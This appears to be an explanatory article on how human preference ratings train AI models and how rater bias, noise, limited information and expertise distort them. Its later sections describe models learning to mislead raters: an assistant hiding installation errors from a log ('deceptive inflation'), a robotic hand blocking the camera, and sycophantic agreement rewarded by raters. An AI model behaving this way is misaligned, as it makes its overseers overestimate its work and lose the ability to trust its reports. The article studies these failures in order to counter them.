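# Human Raters in AI Training: Their Biases, Errors and Limited Expertise, and How Alignment Research Compensates

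## How human ratings train AI systems, and the ways they fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can read two answers and pick the one they prefer. A person who judges outputs is called a rater, and the record of each choice is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these labels to predict raters' judgments, and developers use its scores to train the original model. The method became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Developers also use ratings to find out which of two finished models people prefer.

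### From a click to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) takes its canonical training recipe from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. The recipe begins with a model that has learned to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Suppose a user asks this model what to do about a landlord who is keeping a deposit. The developer has the model write two answers. Answer A is four plain sentences: write to the landlord, set a date, keep a copy, and go to small claims court if nothing happens. Answer B is longer, with headings and a sympathetic opening, and it names a legal deadline for returning deposits.

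A rater sees both answers on one screen and marks a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have a midpoint for ties. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used an eight-point scale with no midpoint in its early work, so the rater had to favor one answer. Lambert notes that developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer the rater chose and which the rater rejected. Both answers may contain errors, so the chosen one is not necessarily correct. The label records only that it looked better than the other.

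The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. In it, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = R(A) − R(B)

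Solving for the gap gives d = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 60 raters in 100 choose A and 40 choose B, the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90/10 split gives about 2.2. Only the gap affects the predicted split, so rewards of 0.41 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 10.41 and 10.

Training arrives at the 0.41 gap by minimizing a penalty. For each label, it computes −ln P(chosen over rejected), then adjusts the reward model to lower the average. On the 60/40 labels, a gap of zero gives an average penalty of 0.693. A gap of 2.2 gives 0.984, because the penalties on the 40 dissenting labels become very large. The average is lowest, at 0.673, when the gap is 0.41. A real dataset rarely has a hundred labels for one pair of answers, though. Its labels are spread over many questions, with few for each, and the reward model has to learn from them which features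 of an answer are associated with being chosen.

The gap doesn't distinguish a weak shared preference from strong disagreement. It is 0.41 if every rater finds A slightly better but wavers, choosing A 60% of the time, and also if 60 raters strongly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rater who always values option A at 1. The rater values option B at 10 in 40% of cases but overlooks it, counting it as 0, in the other 60%. B is worth four times as much on average, yet the rater chooses A 60% of the time.

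In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters never see most of these answers. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Casper and colleagues report that models trained without this penalty often end up producing nonsensical text. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on the labeled pairs themselves and so relies on the same human labels.

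If our rater picked answer B for its headings and warm opening, that label also adds a little weight to those features in answers about tax and illness, and training can amplify the error. Developers then collect new labels, because labels are most useful when they compare answers from the current model or a closely related one. Lambert describes a typical purchase from a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches, with the buyer expecting to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. He says a smaller contract costs about half a million dollars. Meta collected labels for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

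### Who the raters are in 2026

Crowdworkers, who take tasks through online platforms, still do some of this work. Anthropic uses them to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour (adversarial testing), according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Other raters are contractors. The American labour union CWA describes technology companies buying data work through long chains of suppliers, and quotes Kirn Gill II, who rates search quality for Google products but works for a vendor, Telus.

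Specialists are the newer part of the market. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which software engineers set up realistic programming tasks, compared the code that two models wrote and picked the better. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees in the better-paid tier. Pay for specialists varies so widely that a buyer learns little from being told only that the raters are experts. As of 4 December 2026, the advertised rate for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents was $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

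Ordinary users also rate replies when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two versions. Some companies train on these ratings, while others only use them to compare models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list of data sources for Claude 4, which included labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in.

Raters now do more than choose the better of two responses. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about the data company Mercor, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. On Katya's first project, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail the criteria such an answer should meet. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers called the customer only "the client" and did not explain what the data was for. On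 the second project, Katya graded real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

Developers train heavily on tasks that a computer can check automatically, by running a program to see whether it works or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers use rubrics, or lists of criteria. A person or a model writes down once what a good answer must contain, and an AI rater (a model that judges outputs in a person's place) applies the list to every answer the chatbot produces. One wrong criterion then skews the scores of all those answers in the same direction.

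According to Lambert, AI models have largely replaced people in writing example answers for other models to imitate. Academic studies find that preference labels from AI raters perform about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat human labels as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know how much of each they use. In evaluation, AI raters do much of the scoring, but people still create the benchmarks and settle the correct answers. Some research favours sending the hard items to people and the rest to an AI rater. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has more noise and less bias than AI data. Lambert still lists several human biases, including a preference for long answers and certain formatting, and a tendency to be swayed by the opening words.

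### Five ways a rating can be wrong

Some rating errors are noise, meaning they don't consistently favor one kind of answer. Late in a shift, a rater who thinks answer A is better might click on B, or a rater might skip a line and misread an answer's advice about small claims court. Any repetitive job produces mistakes like these, especially one that pays per item and so rewards speed.

With systematic bias, by contrast, raters tend to err in the same direction. Here, many people choose answer B because it is longer and looks organised, and they would do so regardless of the content under its headings.

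Raters may also lack the information they need to judge an answer. The deadline in answer B depends on where the user lives and perhaps on a clause in the lease, so even a careful rater who sees only the question cannot check it. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which developers used ratings of flat images to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move in front of the object, into the raters' line of sight, which looked the same on screen as reaching for it.

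Raters can also lack expertise. Even with the address and the whole lease, a rater who has never studied tenancy law may accept a false deadline, because it reads exactly like a true one. Missing expertise affects generally competent people too. One study in the same survey found that people overlooked security holes in code that an AI assistant had helped to write.

Finally, a rater can judge by their own needs instead of the user's. A lawyer might find answer A perfect because it is short and correct, but the user has never written a formal letter and needs a template. Raters could make the same mistake on Katya's second project, because a reply that sounds stilted to a professional writer may be one that a beginner in English can follow.

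Collecting more ratings reduces only random error. Independent mistakes cancel out as labels accumulate, so the answer raters prefer comes out ahead, but the measured gap is still slightly too small. If one click in ten is random, a true 60/40 split settles at 59/41, and the reward gap at 0.36 instead of 0.41, no matter how many labels the developer buys. More ratings don't remove systematic bias. If raters like headings, adding a thousand more who share that taste only makes the estimate of their preference more precise. When raters haven't seen the lease or don't know the law, extra labels either split evenly, which leaves a gap of zero, or favor the answer that sounds more confident. Adding more lawyers won't bring in the tenant's point of view, though recruiting different kinds of raters might.

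Real datasets contain a mix of these failures. Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates from three well-known RLHF projects and found that raters agreed with each other, or with researchers, 63% to 77% of the time. These rates don't show how much of the disagreement is due to carelessness and how much to honest differences. Standard RLHF treats all of it as noise, so it favors the majority's view where people truly differ.

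### Tractable and fundamental problems

The survey by Casper and colleagues was an early attempt to put the known flaws of RLHF in order, at a time when little public work had done so. It separates tractable problems, which better practice within RLHF could address, from fundamental ones, which would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Fundamental does not mean hopeless here. Developers can still reduce such a problem, or cover it with other safety measures. The survey also deals with reward models and with the final training step, but ten of its entries concern the collection of feedback:

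| Problem | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding representative raters who give good feedback | Tractable | Better selection and training of raters |
| Raters with harmful biases or opinions | Tractable | Better selection and training of raters |
| A malicious rater who plants bad data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
| Slips from lack of time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks |
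| Raters who see only part of the situation | Tractable | Show raters everything the model observes |
| Unrepresentative examples to rate | Tractable | Better curation of the data |
| Tasks too difficult for people to judge | Fundamental | Human cognitive capacity has limits |
| Raters whom a model can mislead | Fundamental | People stay fallible, and training pushes on their weak points |
| Cost against quality | Fundamental | Good, varied examples take more effort |
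| Detailed feedback against quick feedback | Fundamental | Richer annotations take more effort |

The survey says that its line between tractable problems and the rest is not sharp, and a few of its classifications are debatable. It counts missing information as tractable because a developer can show raters whatever the model observes. That would have let raters see what the robotic hand was actually doing. It would not have helped with the deposit question, because the lease was never in the conversation and the model had no more information about it than the rater did.

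Missing expertise counts as a fundamental problem, even though any tenancy lawyer could catch the false deadline. The argument concerns models that outperform every available expert, so hiring one would not solve the problem. But there is evidence that people struggle to check much weaker models. The survey cites an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

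The survey lists the problem of raters who judge by their own needs under two headings. It classifies choosing more representative raters as a tractable problem and fitting a varied society into one reward function as a fundamental one, although according to its appendix the second is a limit of AI alignment in general and is not specific to RLHF.

Scalable oversight refers to research on the difficulty that hiring better raters cannot remove. Casper and colleagues credit the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and define it as the ability to supervise models effectively with limited resources and bandwidth. Under that definition, the problem is that people have too little time to check every output. The term now also covers a harder case, in which the rater has plenty of time but still cannot judge the answer unaided. Some researchers call this work "amplified oversight."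 Its methods help the rater, for instance by splitting the task into smaller questions, having a model list an answer's flaws, or having two models argue opposite sides.

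## Designing comparisons so that style and flattery do not win

Before looking for better raters, a developer can change what its current raters see and which questions they answer. Raters can favor an answer that is no more correct than the alternative because it is longer, better formatted or more confident, because it agrees with the user, or because of which side of the screen it is on. Researchers have measured all of these effects, though some are small and others are partly justified.

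### Length and formatting

Scale AI, which supplies rating data to AI developers, runs a chat application whose users sometimes compare two models' replies to the same message. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a reply won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The effect is weaker across ordinary pairs. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI raters, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and the AI raters chose it in 64.9%. In the dataset behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging about 956 characters compared with 940.

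Longer answers often contain more, so these figures don't show that people like length for its own sake. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from quality, using practicing lawyers as raters. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents that were excellent, good or intermediate on qualities such as depth and precision. The better documents also turned out longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, and lawyers from the original group judged 300 matched pairs. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

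If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half of that 26.6-point drop, or 13.3 points. The better document's original share of the votes was 20.3 points above an even split, so length would explain about two-thirds of its lead. That may overstate the bias, since a weaker document rewritten at greater length could also have gained useful content. Still, length evidently influenced the lawyers, despite their median of ten years' experience.

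A developer can pair answers of similar length. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the training data for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on questions where raters wanted the longer answer.

Formatting has a smaller effect and is easier to deal with. Scale AI's users preferred formatted replies, and two OpenAI models that often returned plain text ranked lower as a result. *From Lists to Emojis* describes a similar preference for lists, links, bold text and emojis, and shows that a reward model can develop a significant format bias when less than 1% of its training data is biased. Displaying both answers in the same plain style removes most of the problem, though it also hides formatting that would have helped the user. Scale AI's users even favored replies that took longer to load,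 perhaps because they assumed the model was thinking. Showing both answers only once both are complete would remove that cue.

### A confident tone hides errors

Confident writing also affects raters, even when their job is to look for errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They first collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of raters checked the texts for ten kinds of error, and another gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the user had written lowered it much less.

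The researchers then varied the tone by adding an instruction to each request they gave five models. One instruction told the model to be cautious, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", another to be authoritative and persuasive, and two more to use very simple or very complex language. With an ordinary version for comparison, this produced 1,500 answers. Raters saw the answers but not the instructions. One group scored quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. They left refusals out of the main results because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

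| Tone of the answers | Raters marked a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone of the answers grew more assertive, raters marked fewer errors while the researchers found more. Raters reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but about one for every eleven the researchers found in the assertive ones. Complex language did not have this effect. Raters marked errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, and the researchers also found fewer in the complex ones.

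The researchers' own checks covered only about 60 answers in each style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three answers and could be chance. The researchers also knew the hypothesis they were testing. But neither point comes close to explaining the difference between 2.2% and 24.6%. A current model probably makes fewer errors on tasks like these than the 2023 models in the study, but that doesn't make raters better at noticing the errors that remain.

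Hiding model names or shuffling the order of answers does not remove the effect of tone, because tone is part of the text. A developer can at least measure that effect by putting the same false statement in a cautious answer and an assertive one, and comparing how many raters catch it in each.

### Agreement with the user

An answer can also win by telling users that they are right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, and one suspected cause is that raters reward it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for evidence of this in hh-rlhf, a dataset of preference labels that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. Then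 they fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from those features.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

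Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions, in which a user states the false belief and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one explaining the mistake and the other agreeing persuasively. They mostly preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. The researchers expected the ratings to be more reliable because the crowdworkers were not the users who had stated the beliefs, so users judging replies to their own mistakes might do worse.

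Agreement is not always a fault, since some users are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account when they measured the effect again in hh-rlhf and two other datasets. One came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put questions to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The other, Community Alignment, was collected from raters in five countries to study differences in values. An AI grader scored how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chosen reply agreed with the user more than the rejected reply did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

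| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Sound factual claims | Unsound moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors asking their own questions | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Recruited raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall effect is modest, and in every dataset the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement occurs where the user was correct. That probably doesn't explain everything Sharma and colleagues found, because their regression included truthfulness as a separate feature. The worrying figure is +23.4, which concerns cases such as quarrels, where Chatbot Arena visitors tended to choose the reply that took their side even though the grader judged their claim unsound.

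Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the role given to raters help explain the differences. Their three datasets also contain different questions and replies from different models, so this is not a controlled test. If their explanation is right, developers should be careful about letting people rate answers to their own disputes. They also recommend checking whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user when the user is wrong, and reweighting the labels if so. This requires someone to decide which users are wrong, which is much harder for a quarrel than for arithmetic.

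### Which answer comes first

Position has a small effect on people. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions and lists display order as only one possible explanation. AI raters are much more sensitive to position, and those in *PRIMEAPE* kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons after the responses swapped positions.

The simplest remedy is to randomize which answer goes on the left, which turns any preference for one side into noise without extra work. A stricter method shows each pair in both orders and counts a verdict only if the same answer wins both times. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested this on AI raters and found that 55.4% of pairs produced a different winner after the swap. If position had no effect and a rater picked the answer it prefers with probability p each time, the two verdicts would differ with probability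 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Inconsistency alone therefore can't explain the result, and position must have influenced some of the raters.

Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments and discards real but weak preferences. A rater who picks the better answer 70% of the time, regardless of position, will give contradictory answers on 42% of pairs, which are then thrown out. Human raters may also remember the first showing, so for them random order is usually enough.

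### Style control in public rankings

Researchers can correct a ranking for style after collecting the votes. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced this method in August 2024 under the name "style control". *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had already made a similar adjustment to a benchmark scored by AI raters.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, start with the Bradley-Terry model, but with a strength for each AI model in place of a reward for each answer. They add terms for the difference between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. With length alone, the formula is:

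P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + γz))), where z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here d is the strength gap between the models and γ is the effect of length, which the regression estimates from all the votes. Dividing by the total length makes z a relative difference, about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

Suppose two models, Brief and Full, answer 400 questions about tenancy. On 200 of them the answers are equally long, and voters split 100 to 100. On the other 200, Full writes 600 tokens to Brief's 400 and wins 120 to 80. Without style control, Full wins 220 of the 400 votes and leads by ln(220/180), or about 0.20. With style control, the even split on equal-length answers implies that d, the difference in strength between the models, is zero. On the other questions, the length difference z is 200/1,000, or 0.2,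 and a 60/40 split requires d + γz to be about 0.41, so the length coefficient γ is about 2. Length therefore accounts for all of Full's lead, and the two models tie.

That is the right result if voters were simply impressed by the longer answers. But voters may have chosen Full because those 200 questions involved an exception to the usual rule and Full used its extra 200 tokens to explain it. The votes and lengths would be the same, so the regression would again show a tie, even though Full had a real advantage.

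Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a worked explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits quality into desirability, which does not depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. Adjusting for length removes some information along with the padding. Deliberately changing length in an experiment, as Yang and colleagues did, gives better evidence than adjusting existing votes, but it requires producing new answers and paying for new ratings.

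The choice of controls can change a model's rank considerably. In Chatbot Arena, the first version of its controls moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models of 2024 and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Scale AI's ranking, controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, and controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. With all the controls applied together, o3 was ninth again.

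In April 2025 the Chatbot Arena team added emojis and emotional tone to its style controls. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, reports that replies with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The next largest, for negative tone, was 0.043 in absolute value. Chatbot Arena published its ranking with and without style control, which at least lets readers see how much the ranking depends on the adjustment.

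### Time, pay and criteria

Looking up a fact takes longer than judging an answer by its tone or length. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who marked errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them 60 pence per pair of answers. The median rater across the experiments earned a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, a rater would spend less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. When raters are paid per item, each fact they look up lowers their hourly wage.

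Raters say they are short of time. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Many had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those workers felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Two-thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when none were available. Unpaid waiting gives workers a reason to hurry when tasks arrive. Most respondents also said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. The survey circulated on social media and through worker networks, so unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond. It also did not measure the accuracy of the workers' labels.

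The workers in the study also complained about unclear evaluation metrics. When criteria are vague, raters supply their own. Hosking and colleagues told raters who gave overall scores to use whatever criteria they thought important, and those raters gave little weight to factual errors.

Tired raters may click at random, which adds noise, or rely more on length and tone, which adds bias. A developer can tell which is happening by comparing labels from the start and end of a shift. Random clicking makes the late labels agree less with other raters' labels, while reliance on length makes raters choose the longer answer more often.

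### The strained-rater hypothesis

Poor conditions might also change which answers raters like. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer replies that immediately comfort the user, validate feelings without reservation and put off advice. They have no direct evidence for this hypothesis. The evidence they cite about strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where people view violent and abusive material.

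They use invented numbers to show how the effect would work. If strained raters produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the overall preference moves by 3 points. This turns an even split into 53/47, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not remove this gap. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and the same material might also shift together, in which case checking whether they agree would not reveal the problem.

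Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. They expect raters' preference for validating replies to grow as the raters see more distressing content. The other four predictions are about finished models. An affected model should use the comforting style mainly in conversations about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all for neutral questions. Models trained by different workforces should differ most in those conversations. Affected models should also spend more of a reply on validation than on guiding the user toward help, and should tend to offer support instead of a stock refusal when a user mentions suicidal thoughts.

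The proposed audit would score the replies of publicly available models for these features. The audit alone would be weak evidence, because the same pattern might appear if a company deliberately trained its model to be warm with distressed users. Testing the prediction about raters would be more direct, but outsiders lack the data. A developer could run that test by recording each rater's hours and recent share of distressing prompts with every label. If raters' preferences stayed stable over time after the developer accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

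### Choosing what the screen asks

Hosking and colleagues found that the most obvious change, asking about accuracy separately from style, only partly helps. They included some answers that the same model had written to a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch didn't make their facts any less true. A poor overall impression had apparently affected the accuracy ratings. Raters who checked for errors first also gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. A developer who wants overall scores to reflect accuracy should therefore ask about accuracy first. If the developer wants independent measurements, different people should answer the two questions.

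More questions also take more time. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues needed a median of 4.7 minutes to score a document against a detailed list of criteria, and 1.9 minutes to choose between two documents. At $125 an hour, the value the researchers put on most of their lawyers' time, that is about $10 against $4. Choosing between two documents also matched the intended order of quality more often, 66.9% of the time against 54.2%. But the better documents were longer, so some of that advantage may come from lawyers favoring length, which a developer wants to avoid. The result is a reason to be wary of long lists of criteria, but it is weaker evidence against adding a single question on accuracy.

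In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), raters saw two answers in random order, without author names, dates or vote counts. They said separately which answer seemed more human and which they preferred, so analysts could see where the two judgments differed. Hiding this information takes almost no effort. Scale AI hides the models' names until after the vote. It lets users skip a comparison only before they have seen the replies, so that the replies can't influence who skips.

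Scale AI's users can also answer "both good" or "both bad", but neither means "cannot tell". In the landlord's deposit example, suppose that 20 of 100 raters know that answer B's deadline is false and choose A. The other 80 guess, and 52 pick B because it sounds more certain, so B wins 52 to 48. If all 80 had used a "cannot tell" button, A would have won 20 to 0, and the developer would have known to send the question to a lawyer.

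The button works only if raters realize that they are guessing, and those who miss the errors in assertive answers may not. Raters paid per item can also use it to skip hard comparisons. A tie button also hides small differences. When two answers had received the same helpfulness score, raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Time allowances are the most expensive of these measures. A developer can set them by timing careful raters who look up every checkable claim, and then pay by the hour so that checking doesn't cost the rater money. Hourly pay removes the incentive to work fast, so the developer gets fewer labels for the same budget. Yang and colleagues let lawyers spend up to 20 minutes on each judgment, but the median comparison took less than two. Because raters may not use the time they are given, a developer who wants facts checked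 should also ask for the source that settles each one.

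## Choosing raters who can judge the task

A well-designed comparison still fails if the rater can't tell which answer is right. Even a careful rater may lack knowledge of the subject, time to check, or some of the relevant information. In the landlord example, a lawyer would know the law and might need less time, but still wouldn't have the lease, which isn't shown on the screen.

Before recruiting new raters, a developer can test whether its current ones make mistakes because they lack time, information or expertise. It can have them judge a few dozen questions with known answers again, first with more time and then with the documents they were missing. If they still choose wrongly, they probably lack expertise. This test costs much less than hiring specialists to fix errors that more time would have prevented.

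### What the rater does not see

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early work on RLHF, describes an algorithm, developed with DeepMind, that showed a person two short clips of a simulated robot and asked which came closer to the goal. About 900 of these judgments, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to teach a robot to do a backflip. Training a robotic hand to grasp objects went less well. Raters couldn't tell from a flat image how far the hand was from the object, and the hand learned to block their view.

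The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters estimate depth. A robotics expert watching the original clips might have been more suspicious, but couldn't have measured the depth.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI assistant may try to install software, and the rater reads the log. If the installation works, the log reports success. If it fails, the log shows an error message, unless the assistant has redirected its errors elsewhere, in which case the log is empty. A rater who sees an empty log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

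Suppose, with invented numbers, that no attempt at an installation is worth 0 to the user, a failure with an error message is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks that no attempt and a hidden failure are equally likely values it at −3, the average of 0 and −6. A hidden failure therefore looks better to the rater than a reported one. If these values are also rewards in the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 1 means that the rater prefers the empty log to the error message 73% of the time.

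If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that reports its errors is worth 3 on average, while one that hides them is worth 2. But the rater values the one that hides errors at 3.5, so training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds would prevent this, because an empty log would look worse to them than an error message.

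Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", because the assistant earns a higher reward by making the rater overestimate its work. Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem, which the researchers call "overjustification". For example, some programs print nothing when they install correctly. If raters take the lack of output to mean that the assistant never tried, the assistant learns to produce a long log that they would rather not read. The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

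When the rater's limited view leads training to the wrong behavior, at least one of two problems, deceptive inflation or overjustification, must be present. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the rater. How good an assistant looks equals how good it is, plus the rater's average overestimate, minus the rater's average underestimate. If one assistant is best and a second only looks best, the second looks better while doing worse, so the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Deceptive inflation means the rater overestimates it more, and overjustification means the rater underestimates it less while its work gets worse. The result also applies to direct preference optimization.

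In principle, a developer could correct for this by modeling what each rater sees and believes. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the installation task. Standard RLHF missed the best behavior in all four. The corrected method found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the other version because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the ratings can't show which setting the rater would prefer.

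Real raters would be harder to model, because their beliefs differ and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Showing raters more, for example by letting them run the installed program, is usually more practical. If that costs too much every time, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive ratings based on the full record with many cheap ones based on the log.

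### What the rater assumes about the model

Even a rater who sees everything in a clip has to guess what the model will do after it ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A perfect driver should take the cliff road. But if a rater prefers that road because they assume the car drives perfectly, and the trained car only roughly copies the route, it may go over the edge.

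The researchers first simulated this on a small grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, training on preferences based on the belief that the agent was perfect gave an average score of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for preferences based on its true error rate. But when the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, assuming perfection gave the better score, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

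To see whether such beliefs affect real people, the researchers recruited 259 participants for a study with a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks, the researchers analyzed responses from 46 people per group.

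People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only the answers participants gave with the highest confidence, so the effect on ordinary ratings could differ.

Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to tell raters about a model's known limitations and to keep showing them examples of its current behavior as training proceeds. The examples have to be representative, because showing only the model's successes would bias the labels. For a chatbot, a random sample of recent answers with the errors marked might work, but the study didn't test text.

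### Google's contractors and the skip button

A developer also has to decide what raters should do when they know a question is beyond them. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported, based on internal guidance, that Google had changed its policy for contractors at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company, who evaluate its Gemini models. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarizes that report, the old guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or math. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing, or if it had harmful content that required a consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping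 was to pass the task to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but together help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood.

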